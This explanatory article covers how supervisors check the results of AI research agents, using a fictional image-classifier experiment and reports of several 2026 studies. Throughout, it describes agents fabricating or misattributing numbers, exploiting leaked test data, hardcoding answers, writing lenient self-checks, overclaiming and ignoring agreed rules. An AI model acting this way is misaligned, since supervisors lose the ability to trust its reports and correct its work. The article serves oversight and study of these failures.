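# Supervising an intern-level AI researcher: how its experimental results are checked before they are trusted

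## What an AI research intern does, and what it means to trust its results

An AI research intern is an AI system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person up to a few days. Most of the tasks come from machine learning, the study of programs that learn from examples. The system is an agent, an AI model that acts through tools. It writes and runs code, reads the output and decides what to do next. The supervisor is the person who sets the task and is responsible for the result. A supervisor might ask in the morning whether a change to a training method helps, and by evening have code, result files and a written report with a table of scores, which someone must then decide whether to trust.

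OpenAI set a public goal of building an AI research intern. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an October 2025 livestream that an "intern-level AI research assistant" was plausible by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. The company declared the intern goal met on September 6, 2026. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines a research intern as a system that handles "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of which would take an experienced person several days. It also sorts the work of OpenAI's agents by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. In January 2026, the largest category was writing research and infrastructure code. By August, technical help and monitoring runs had also grown noticeably, while high-level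 planning remained a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Jungco (2026) calculates in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* that this equals 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day. The figure measures only how long agents ran, and an agent can run all night without producing anything useful.

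OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, excluding tasks whose outcome it could not establish, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A follow-up in November, using a new method, found that agents completed 35% of tasks of that length without intervention in October, up from 13% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For two-to-four-hour tasks, the share rose from 23% to 46%. Agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing code for running finished models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so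 the rise may not be due only to better agents.

OpenAI set this target, wrote the definition and took the measurements, and it also sells the agents. It repeated the 3.1 figure in *the work now within reach*, a business essay that also discusses how customers come to spend more. The company calls its measurements preliminary, and outsiders cannot verify them without its internal logs.

### One small experiment, from data to report

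Suppose a supervisor wants to train an image classifier, a program that identifies what is in a photograph, by using blurred pictures first and sharp ones later. The supervisor suspects that the program will then learn broad shapes before details, and asks an agent to test whether the method helps, using 50,000 correctly labeled photographs of ten kinds of animal. (The example and its numbers are fictional.)

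The agent first divides the photographs into three sets. It puts 40,000 into the training data, from which the classifier learns by predicting a label, comparing it with the right answer and adjusting its internal numbers slightly. Another 5,000 become the validation data, which the agent uses to make choices, such as whether the blur should last for five, ten or twenty passes through the training data. It trains a classifier with each setting and keeps the setting with the best validation score. The last 5,000 are the test data, a held-out set that the agent uses only to test the final result, never for training or for making choices along the way.

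The separate test set is needed because the winning blur setting's validation score tends to be too high. The setting won partly because it was better and partly because it happened to do well on those particular validation photographs, and that luck won't carry over to new ones. If information from the test data reaches training, tuning or the choice of method, which researchers call leakage, the test scores will be too high as well.

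The agent also needs a metric, a number it uses to judge success. Here the metric is accuracy, the share of photographs the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy suits this case because the ten animals are about equally common. If nine in ten photographs showed dogs, a program that always answered "dog" would score 90%.

An accuracy of 92% means little without something to set it against. The baseline is the existing method, run under stated conditions: in this case the same network, trained for the same number of passes on sharp pictures throughout. And since training involves chance (the network starts from random values and sees the photographs in random order), the agent repeats each method with several seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices, so that someone can repeat them exactly or vary them on purpose. One execution with fixed code, data, settings and seed is a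 run. With five seeds for each method, the agent has ten runs to compare on the test data:

| Seed | Baseline accuracy (%) | Blur-first accuracy (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.0 | 92.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 91.5 | 91.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 92.4 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 91.3 | 91.9 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 91.4 | 91.9 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 91.2 | 92.0 | 0.8 |

If the agent had tried only seed 3, it would have found a gain of 1.6 points, twice the average. Using only seed 2 would have made the trick look nearly useless.

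Finally, the agent writes in its report that blurring the pictures early in training raises accuracy from 91.2% to 92.0%. The runs also leave records (the code, settings, logs and result files). A busy supervisor reads the report and may never open the records.

### What trusting the result involves

A supervisor trusts a result when she decides to act on it, whether by building the next experiment on it, publishing it, or paying for the compute (time on the processors that train models) to run a larger version. She can find the blur result interesting without trusting it, but making blurring the default for a month of expensive training means trusting it. The same report can be trustworthy enough for one purpose but not for another, so supervisors match the amount of checking to the purpose. The decision to trust a result depends on three questions, which need different evidence.

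*Did the run happen as reported?* This is a factual question that a supervisor can usually answer from the records. There should be ten result files, one for each of five seeds per method, and the scores should average to the reported 91.2 and 92.0. The check might show that only eight of the ten runs finished, or that 92.0 is a validation score entered in the column for test scores. Agents' reports fail such checks often enough to make the checks worthwhile.

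*Was the experiment valid?* A run can happen exactly as reported and still be worthless as a test. Suppose the photographs are video frames, so nearly identical pictures appear in both the training and the test data. Or suppose the agent trained the baseline for 40 passes and the blurred version for 60. The numbers in the table would still be genuine, and rerunning the code would reproduce them. Published tests can also be flawed. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a popular test of coding ability, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Even if someone ran a model on that test carefully and reported the score honestly, the score would partly reflect how the model copes with broken tasks.

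*Does the conclusion follow?* If the runs happened and the comparison was fair, the evidence supports a gain of about 0.8 points for this network on these photographs. It does not yet support the claim that classifiers learn better when they see shapes before details, because the agent tried only one network and one collection of photographs and never tested whether the order matters. Blurring photographs at random throughout training might work just as well, in which case the gain would be real but the explanation wrong. The news article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) made a similar mistake when it described the 3.1 agent-workdays as more than three days of research output for every human day. The number was right, but it measures how long the agents ran, which doesn't show how much research they produced.

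### Choosing experiments and reporting them

The best recent measurement of research skill, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), gives little support to the idea that a supervisor can use a model's skill at research to judge how far to trust its results. It tested how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the outcomes, and it split the work between two agents to isolate that skill. The Researcher, the model under test, describes each experiment in words and reads what comes back, but never writes or sees code. A Coder, always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and writes the report.

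Twenty models worked on eight machine-learning tasks, with six seeds per task and 40 hours on a single processor for each attempt. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, worked with the same Coder under the same limits. The main measure is a compute multiplier. A model that needs 10 processor-hours to reach a score that took the best expert attempt 20 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The model was therefore more efficient than the best expert attempts, but how much more is quite uncertain.

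Opus 5.5 got that multiplier by reading reports that other parts of the system protected. The Coder was instructed to declare an experiment failed rather than alter it or fill in important gaps, to draw no conclusions, and to copy scores exactly as a scoring program printed them. It could not modify that program. Another AI system checked every report for research advice and leaked test scores before release. A supervisor can infer very little from a high multiplier under these conditions about how the same model would report on its own runs.

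In everyday delegation, one agent does both jobs. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this with Opus 4.8 and detected no loss. The multiplier was 0.80 when one agent worked alone and 0.84 when the work was divided, though the agent working alone was slightly more prone to chase chance fluctuations in the validation score. But the scores came from a tool outside the agent's control, so this too measures the quality of the final product and not of the agent's account of it.

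Claude Fable 5.1 also had a weakness in interpreting results. In the transcripts that the two researchers reviewed, the strongest human experts first measured how much scores varied from run to run, and later discarded any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. The model rarely re-ran an experiment with a different seed. This is an impression from reading transcripts, not a count, but it accompanies a multiplier of 1.7 for the same model (interval 0.75 to 3.70). In TasteVal the habit wastes some processor-hours, because a held-out test determines the final score regardless of how the model interprets its earlier runs. In the blur experiment, an agent with the same habit might run seed 3, see 1.6 points and report that as the finding.

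TasteVal's tasks are also cleaner than most research because each comes with a scoring method. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld that method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. Without it, the models built their own evaluation sets. The older Opus 4.5 mostly split these off from its training data, and scores on them often predicted the real test score poorly.

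### How an AI intern differs from a human one

Supervisors can use some of what they know about overseeing junior researchers, but AI agents produce far more work than an intern does. In *how agents are transforming work*, OpenAI reported that median use of its coding agent in the research department, measured by the text the agent produced, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. EconoTimes reported that by October the median researcher there was using $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile were using $23,000 worth. More expensive models explain part of the rise in spending, but there is still too much output for anyone to read all of it the way they would read an intern's weekly write-up.

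An AI agent can leave a nearly complete log of its commands, files and error messages, whereas a human intern leaves a notebook and what they remember. TasteVal's Coder had to keep the code, settings and reasoning behind each submission in an audit folder, with enough detail for someone to reproduce the submission from that folder alone. Logs need to be stored safely, because an agent that can write to a log file can usually overwrite it too.

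Supervision of human interns relies partly on their memory and their concern for their reputation. An intern who once let test data leak into training remembers the embarrassment and wants a good reference at the end of the summer. An AI agent often starts a task with only its instructions and the files it is given, so a lesson from earlier work carries over only if somebody writes it there. The agent also has no career to lose if it makes up a number. It can have a track record, but that record belongs to a particular version of a model, and the next version may behave differently.

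Repeating work costs much less with an AI agent than with a human expert. An Opus 5.5 attempt at a TasteVal task cost $282 on average, including processor time, while an expert's cost $9,123. Few supervisors would ask a person to redo a week's work from scratch to see whether it comes out the same, but they can routinely ask an agent to. Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 experiments nine times each with fresh seeds to learn how noisy the scores were. The low cost also makes it easy for an agent to try twenty variants and report the best.

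Copies of a model also tend to share its mistakes, whereas two human interns who check each other's code have different training and blind spots. If a model misunderstands a default setting in a software library, it may well write the error into the code, and a second copy reviewing that code may well miss it. Agreement among ten copies is probably much weaker evidence that a result is correct than agreement among ten people, though how much weaker depends on the kind of error.

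Supervisors increasingly use a second AI system, called an auditor, to check the AI researcher's work. Two numbers describe how good such a check is. Recall is the share of real errors that the auditor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that it flags by mistake. If 20 of 100 reports contain an error, and an auditor flags 15 of those 20 and 8 of the 80 sound reports, its recall is 75% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. It misses five faulty reports, and 8 of its 23 warnings, about a third, are false.

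Jaffe and Sherburn used an auditor built on Opus 5.5 to look for submissions that had gained their scores in ways the task forbids, most commonly by training on the validation data. It flagged none of the final submissions from Opus 5.5 itself. The researchers confirmed every flagged submission by hand, which removes false alarms but doesn't show what the auditor missed. The value of Opus 5.5's clean record as evidence therefore depends on the auditor's recall, the share of real violations it catches. Measuring recall requires checking a sample of unflagged submissions, or planting violations and counting how many the auditor finds.

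## The errors found in experiments run by AI agents

How much an auditor catches depends on the kind of error. The table lists the main kinds, with the blur experiment as the example. In most cases, the finished report looks much as it would if the work were sound.

| Error | What it is | What a reader of the report sees |
|---|---|---|
| Silent bug | A programming error that lets the experiment finish normally but makes its result wrong | A plausible score, although the blur function never ran and every picture stayed sharp |
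| Leakage | Test data influences the training or the agent's choices | An impressive score on photographs that the report describes as unseen |
| Weak baseline | The agent gives the existing method less training, worse settings or poorer data than the new one | A large gain over a method with a familiar name |
| Misreported baseline | The agent gives the existing method a score that differs from the one it really achieved | A baseline of 90.2% where the runs averaged 91.2% |
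| P-hacking | The agent tries many analyses or runs and reports the favourable ones as if they were the only ones | One clean comparison, with no count of the attempts |
| Misattributed number | Some run did produce the figure, but the report assigns it to the wrong experiment, metric or run | A precise figure, such as a validation score in the column for test scores |
| Fabricated number | No run produced the figure | An equally precise figure |
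| Undisclosed change of data or metric | The agent swaps the data or the measure of success and leaves this out of the report | An answer to the original question that really comes from a tenth of the photographs |
| Conclusion stronger than the evidence | The claim goes further than anything the runs tested | "Classifiers learn better when they see shapes first", after tests on one network |

People outside a project can rarely check for these errors. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run. A supervisor is in a better position because she can keep the seeds and logs from her own agent's runs.

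Silent bugs are hard to notice because nothing visibly goes wrong. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) contrasts them with crash bugs, which stop the program or leave it hanging. No general rule works for spotting silent bugs, because what counts as correct output depends on the function, the data and the setting.

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, collected 800 research runs by AI agents and compared the reports with the code and logs. In one run, an agent rebuilt a published method for reading the body's internal clock from gene activity. Its version gave the same time for every sample and was right for 16.7% of them, the rate expected from guessing. The code was almost certainly broken, but the agent reported as a finding that the method must depend on features of real gene activity that the synthetic test data lacked.

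Other runs in the collection show leakage and a weak baseline. One agent sent its predictions to the scoring service 128 times and kept the settings that did best on the hidden test data. Another agent reported that a simple forecasting model had an error of 5.95%, against 48.79% for a neural network. The agent had given only the simple model the recent values of the quantity to forecast, which were the most useful information available.

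An agent can fabricate a number by reporting an assumption as a result. After removing half of the connections in a small neural network, one agent reported that the network used 596 picojoules of energy. The results file gave 1,191.4 picojoules, the same as before the removal. No run had produced the lower figure. The agent had halved the original, assuming without saying so that half the connections would use half the energy.

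### Into the Unknown

In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), one of the most demanding recent tests, agents had to do new science. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed fifteen follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science. As far as they knew, nobody had published these follow-ups. Nine agents each attempted all fifteen without a time limit, producing 135 submissions, each with a paper, its code and its logs.

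A submission has to pass three gates. The integrity gate checks for fabrication and unverifiable claims. For example, every number in the paper must trace to an entry in the logs. The completeness gate checks that the required files are there, such as a plan written before the evaluation runs. The sufficiency gate checks whether the work meets the scientific standard the scientist set. Each gate has a list of criteria, which the agents could read in advance. Under the strict rule, a submission that fails one criterion fails the whole gate.

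Twenty-one of the 135 submissions passed the integrity gate. Only one passed the completeness gate and none passed the sufficiency gate, so none passed all three. The integrity results varied enormously between agents:

| Agent's model | Integrity criteria passed | Submissions passing every integrity criterion (of 15) | Submissions passing at least 90% of them (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 11 | 13 |
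| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 6 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 0 | 0 |

Newer models from the same company mostly did better. GPT-6 Astra passed the gate on 11 problems, compared with 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 passed on 4, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 passed on none. But Opus 5 met fewer of the criteria than the older Opus 4.8.

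The strict rule makes good agents look worse than they are. If there were 15 independent criteria, for example, an agent that met each one 98% of the time would meet all 15 about 74% of the time, and an agent that met each one 90% of the time would meet all 15 about 21% of the time. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 come close to this pattern. A strict failure may therefore mean that there was one small discrepancy or that the agent never ran the experiment.

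The other six agents failed a third or more of the integrity criteria, so small faults don't explain their results. Lowering the threshold to 90% raises the number of submissions that pass the integrity gate from 21 to 31, all still from the same three agents. At that threshold, 15 submissions pass the completeness gate and 12 pass the sufficiency gate, with each gate counted separately.

Of the 114 submissions that failed on integrity, 90 had a paper that didn't match its code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. Agents used held-out data during development in 23 submissions and misreported baselines in 15. Only two submissions presented values typed directly into the program as computed results. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) re-examined the grading in *Beyond fabrication* and also found that most failures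 were mismatches between the paper and the work. In a sample they labelled by hand, most unsupported numbers were misattributed rather than invented.

The grader was an AI model, GPT-6 Astra, which judged each submission four times. Lee and colleagues checked its consistency on 52 submissions, and all four integrity verdicts agreed for 86.5% of them. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the grader, the figure was 69.2%. They also compared the grading with the scientists' criticisms of the papers, and the two agreed fairly well on major weaknesses. But the scientists were reviewing papers, so this agreement is weak evidence that the grader read the logs correctly.

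GPT-6 Astra also graded its own submissions, so it may have favoured them. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had another company's model regrade 30 submissions, it ranked the companies' agents in the same order but passed twice as many submissions. This gives the ranking some independent support, but the figure of 21 passes depends a good deal on the choice of grader.

### What other studies counted

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 80% of agents' experiments had fabricated or invalid results, a finding that Lee and colleagues cite. The figure is based on ten tasks attempted by one agent, Claude Code running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of them, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data. Typically the code had failed to run, and the agent made up plausible numbers without mentioning the failure, even when its instructions told it not to fabricate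 results. This suggests that the failure occurred often in 2025, but ten tasks and one model that is now old are weak evidence about current rates.

Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *RIDAR*, looked at many more runs. They had six agents attempt 50 tasks each and used two AI models to search the logs for 14 types of violation. The search produced 3,964 findings and left only one of the 300 runs without any. More than half of the findings fell into two types:

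- Scientific reporting manipulation accounted for 1,541 findings. In these cases the agent did the work but described it in a way that the records contradict.
- Contribution inflation accounted for 741. Here the agent overstated the scope or certainty of a result or its own part in it, or concealed an important limitation.

The other twelve types, which include fabricated results and selective reporting, share the remaining 1,682 findings.

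A contest entry for classifying plant diseases shows how such misreporting can happen. The agent selected several image models to combine, then tested the stability of its choice by repeating the selection on 40 random resamples of its predictions, a technique called a bootstrap. One model was selected in 38 of the 40 resamples, another in 25 and a third in 22. The agent later added a different model, which the test had never included, and did not repeat the test. Its report still described the selection as bootstrap-validated and stated that the chosen core had appeared in more than 90% of the resamples, although only one of the three models had.

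On 60 runs annotated by human experts, 87% of RIDAR's findings matched a violation the experts had marked, and RIDAR found 83% of the marked violations. At the same rates, about 500 of its 3,964 findings on the 300 runs would be false alarms, and it would have missed roughly 700 real violations. These errors partly cancel out, so the total number of violations would be about right, but a supervisor would still need to check each finding before relying on it.

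Fei and colleagues covered more fields in their 800 runs. They made 100 tasks from published papers in seven sciences and gave each task to eight agents. An AI judge searched the records for 45 patterns of failure and found about 16 per run. It found overclaiming or concealed negative results in 78.1% of runs, conclusions that didn't follow from the method in 77.5%, and code that differed from the method described in 72.1%. Crashes and other engineering failures made up only 7.9% of the cases. The judge agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs, but Fei and colleagues don't report how well it did on each pattern, so the percentages for individual patterns are less certain than they look.

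In one of the overclaiming cases, an agent compared two programs that detect objects in images and reported a "9.8× improvement" from adding a step that separates coarse detail from fine. The standard detector scored 0.015 and the new one 0.150, on a metric that runs from 0 to 1 and on which a usable detector scores well above 0.5. The ratio is correct, but it compares two detectors that don't work. The agent argued that the relative gain was the robust finding despite the low scores. The new detector was also one and a half times as large as the old one, so its size, rather than the extra step, may have produced the difference.

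The judge found invented results in 3 of 100 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and in 36 of 100 with Qwen3.7-Max, but unsupported claims were about equally common across all eight agents. Fei and colleagues conclude that stronger models are unlikely to eliminate unsupported claims. *Into the Unknown*, which tested newer models, gives some reason to doubt this. Its grader found a mismatch between paper and code in all 15 submissions from Opus 4.8, but in 5 from Opus 5.5 and none from GPT-6 Astra.

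These studies should not be averaged into a single error rate, because their tasks and definitions differ too much. RIDAR deliberately left the test answers where the agents could access them, with instructions not to use them to develop the method. That helps explain why 88% of runs on one set of machine-learning contests exploited the test data or the scoring program. Fei and colleagues' judge sometimes applied a standard the agent could not have known. It marked down one run for measuring how many small firms had adopted digital tools, because the source paper had measured prediction error, but the agent had seen only the paper's premise and open question.

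The studies also don't show how often an intern-level AI researcher makes errors under supervision, since their agents worked alone and often on open-ended problems. Agents may well make fewer errors on narrower tasks. RIDAR found 17.6 violations per run when the agent carried out a whole research project, and 6 to 7 when it only had to improve a given score. But the full projects also required more documents, which left more room for violations.

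### Carelessness and deliberate gaming

A wrong number in an agent's report may come from a mistake or from a shortcut that the agent recognised and took, and a supervisor can't tell which from the number alone. Researchers call the second reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way the task's author did not intend. The difference matters because an agent trying to raise its score may find a way around a check that would catch a mistake.

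Much of the evidence points to carelessness rather than an attempt to deceive. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 submissions and found that in 58 of them the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four types of mathematical function at two settings but left one setting out of the program that launched the runs. It then wrote a completeness check that took its list of expected runs from the same program, so the check reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete even though four of the planned runs had never started.

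Cases in which an agent finds a serious flaw and reports its conclusion anyway are harder to classify. Fei and colleagues recorded this failure in 82.5% of runs, more often than any other. One agent reported that a simple model for forecasting a building's heating and cooling load had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. In its own review, the agent wrote that the network was almost certainly broken and that the headline finding was "therefore uninterpretable", but the abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure. The agent hadn't hidden the problem, but a supervisor who read only the abstract would have missed it.

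In other runs the agent plainly chose the shortcut. One task was to learn to solve a set of equations from training examples. A file supplied with the task gave the exact solution to one of the equations, so the agent submitted that formula and never read the training data. Its log shows that it knew where the formula came from. Another agent, asked to search for the best design for a quantum error-correction code, submitted a program that returned a stored answer. The program ran a real search only if someone changed a setting, which the grader never did. The agent described this openly in the program's documentation, and it may have found the stored answer through a genuine search earlier.

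*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), a study of agents playing games, offers two reasons to regard such behaviour as deliberate. Models sometimes acknowledge a rule in their written reasoning before they break it, and a model that has cheated once almost always cheats again. The written reasoning is stronger evidence, because a model that had misread a rule would also keep breaking it. Transcripts also provide some evidence that p-hacking is deliberate. In InnovationEval, a 2026 case study described by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, agents submitted the best of many near-identical runs with little or no disclosure, and their transcripts showed that they were aware of the practice.

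Researchers can also plant a shortcut and see whether agents take it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) did this with machine-learning tasks that contained leaks, such as near-copies of test items in the training data. AI judges classified the submitted solution as reward hacking in 57.1% of their decisions. The rate was 72.5% for near-copies and 16.3% on a task where the data held no real pattern to learn. Agents often used the test labels to compare candidate models on that task too, but the judges were told to count this only if the final solution depended on the leak. The results do not always show that agents recognised the leak as a shortcut. Prompts that drew attention to the experiment's validity did not reliably reduce reward hacking.

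## Fixing the evaluation and guarding the test data before the run

Some errors are easier to prevent than to find. An agent can't tune its method on test photographs it never received, and it can't quietly switch to a metric that makes its results look better if the supervisor wrote the metric down before the first run. Before any training, the supervisor therefore writes a brief that settles how to judge the experiment and puts the test data out of the agent's reach.

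### The research brief

A research brief is a short document that the supervisor gives to the agent and keeps a copy of. Princeton University's *REFORMS*, a checklist that 19 researchers agreed on for science based on machine learning, asks for a precise statement of the decisions behind a study, because each of them can change the conclusions. A brief for the blur experiment could look like this:

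| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does training on blurred photographs first raise accuracy on new photographs, for this network and these ten animals? |
| Metric | Accuracy on the test photographs, averaged over five seeds, and also listed for each animal |
| Baseline | The same network, trained on sharp photographs for the same 40 passes |
| Data splits | The agent gets 40,000 training and 5,000 validation photographs. The supervisor keeps the 5,000 test photographs. Frames from one video all go into the same set. |
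| Compute budget | 25 training runs: nine to choose between three lengths of blurring, ten for the final comparison and six spare in case of crashes |
| Stopping rule | Stop after the ten final runs. No new variants or extra seeds once anyone has seen a test score. |
| Failure | An average gain below 0.5 points, or a fall of more than 3 points for any animal |
| Log | Every run, including crashes and abandoned ideas, with its code version, settings, seed, score and purpose |

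The failure line is probably the hardest to write, since the supervisor has to decide how small a gain would be useless to her. If she sets the threshold after seeing a gain of 0.4, she may well decide that 0.4 is enough. Writing the line before the run is a modest form of preregistration, in which researchers record their plan before they see the results.

The instructions given to agents in *BAITBENCH*, the study with planted shortcuts, are a useful model for the log. The agent had to run the unmodified baseline first, could edit only one file, and had to record each attempt in a table with the code version, the score, a short description and the outcome (kept, discarded or crashed). Those instructions did not limit the number of attempts. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) describes a search with a fixed number of experiments, but the researcher sets that number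 in the agent's opening prompt, so the limit holds only if the agent obeys it.

### Why a brief is not enough

Agents often exploit leaks even when told not to. In *BAITBENCH*, an explicit rule against it lowered the rate of reward hacking only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference.

Longer assignments bring other problems. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data has drifted from what a model expects. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credits and separate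 processors for experiments. The original researchers graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the researchers without seeing their answer.

The agents handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents also stopped following rules they had acknowledged at the start. They were supposed to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a reviewing agent judged that they had explored enough. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both papers broke the nine-page limit. Each agent spent less than half of its credits, although it could check its spending at any time and had instructions encouraging it to use what remained.

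For a supervisor, the agents' most serious fault was presenting underpowered negative results as findings. An experiment is underpowered if it is too small to detect the effect being tested. Suppose the blur experiment used one seed and 500 test photographs. Chance in the choice of photographs would typically shift each accuracy by about 1.3 points, so a real gain of 0.8 points could easily look like no gain. The agent working on data drift tried six approaches, rejected them all within fourteen hours on small or artificial tests, and argued that no such detector could exist. One of the original researchers called this "a huge leap". The agent's own AI reviewer also kept rejecting the drafts, and the agent responded mostly by adding caveats.

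Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-drift project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software. This agent reread its instructions at every turn, and a program restarted it if it stopped early. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it started writing the paper. It found real data with the right kind of drift, which the first agent had hardly used, but its experiments were again too small.

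Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the question their own way. A software fault also reset the Opus agents' sessions, 14 times in one project and five in the other. Each reset erased some of the agent's accumulated context, which could explain part of the forgetting, though Kirgis and colleagues doubt that it changed the outcome. The questions were also much more open-ended than an intern's usual task. But the agents' failures to keep to page limits and use their budgets had little to do with how hard the research was, so supervisors should expect similar lapses on long tasks with these models.

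A supervisor can enforce some lines of the brief with software. The program that launches training can block any run after the twenty-fifth, write the log itself, and withhold test scores until all ten final models exist. She can also add a line to the brief saying what would make the result inconclusive, such as fewer than five completed pairs of runs. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to produce a paper and could not abstain, which Kirgis and colleagues think may have pushed one of them towards its negative claim.

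### When the average prefers the worse candidate

The brief for the blur experiment requires accuracy to be reported for each animal because an average can hide a large drop for one of them. If blurring raised accuracy by 1.5 points for nine of the animals and lowered it by 5.5 points for wolves, the average would still rise by 0.8 points, even though the classifier would be worse for a supervisor who needs it to recognise wolves.

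Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, call it an inversion when the overall score ranks a worse candidate above a better one. They had an agent improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns. The existing model predicted too much fire in regions where fires are rare. The obvious remedy is a term that lowers the predictions, but the same term can damage the predictions for boreal forest, the northern conifer forest, which really does burn. The agent produced a strong and a gentle version of one such remedy:

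| Candidate | Overall score | Change in boreal score |
|---|---|---|
| Strong version | 0.6774 | −0.086 |
| Gentle version | 0.6767 | −0.004 |

The overall scores differ by less than the evaluation noise, so they give no reason to prefer either version. An agent that chose by overall score alone would pick the strong version and ruin the boreal predictions. In this run, a separate AI model examined the regional results, and the strong version was rejected.

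Srinivasan and Paragiri argue that someone other than the agent should make this decision, because the agent is trying to raise the same score that misleads it. Their evidence is suggestive. An agent working alone found a real improvement but damaged the boreal regions, even though its prompt already required regional checks. However, they describe the inversion as one clean case and chose a task with the conflict built in, so the study doesn't show how often inversions occur.

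Reporting by subgroup takes almost no extra work, but the results are noisier. Each animal has about 500 test photographs, so chance alone can easily move its accuracy by a point, and with ten animals one or two will probably fall even if blurring harms none of them. The brief therefore tolerates a fall of up to 3 points. The supervisor should choose the subgroups in advance, and she can keep some of them to herself. Srinivasan and Paragiri's agent never saw the regional groupings used in the analysis, so it could not write rules aimed at them.

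### How information leaks from the test data

Human researchers made leakage errors long before agents did. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) gathered reviews from 17 fields that together identified 294 affected papers. Complex models had seemed far better at predicting civil wars than logistic regression, a much older and simpler statistical method, but that advantage disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leaks. By May 2024, the running list in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals depend on which fields someone has reviewed, so they are not error rates.

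A leakage rate can be calculated from a more recent review, *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, which covers 119 evaluations of programs that detect schizophrenia from recordings of brain activity. It found leakage in 74 and none in 25; the other 20 were unclear. The median of the best reported accuracies was 97% with leakage and 86% without. The two groups contain different studies, so leakage may not account for the whole gap.

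Duplicates are the simplest kind of leak. If the same photograph of a lynx appears under two file names, one copy can end up in the training data and the other in the test data, and the classifier can label the test copy correctly because it was trained on the other. A program can find exact copies by comparing files, but finding cropped or resized copies requires comparing the images themselves. Agents can also create duplicates when they handle a rare class by copying its examples until there are enough, which is a common method. An agent that does this before splitting the data will put copies of the same examples in both the training and test sets.

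Preprocessing leaks information when the agent calculates something from all the data and then uses it in training. It might adjust every photograph by the average brightness of all 50,000, or fill gaps in a table with averages that include the test rows. One of the civil-war studies filled in missing values for its training and test data together. The remedy is to split the data first, calculate from the training data only, and apply the result to the rest. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a comparison across 2,047 datasets, ranks leakage through selection as the most damaging kind and leakage through estimation, such as a shared average, as the least. A supervisor should therefore worry more about an agent that used all the labels to pick its input features than about one that averaged brightness across all the photographs.

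Some input features encode the answer. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for high blood pressure. In the animal collection, a wildlife park's watermark might appear only on the wolf photos. Software can flag a feature that predicts suspiciously well on its own, but someone who knows the subject has to decide whether the feature would be available and legitimate to use when the model makes real predictions.

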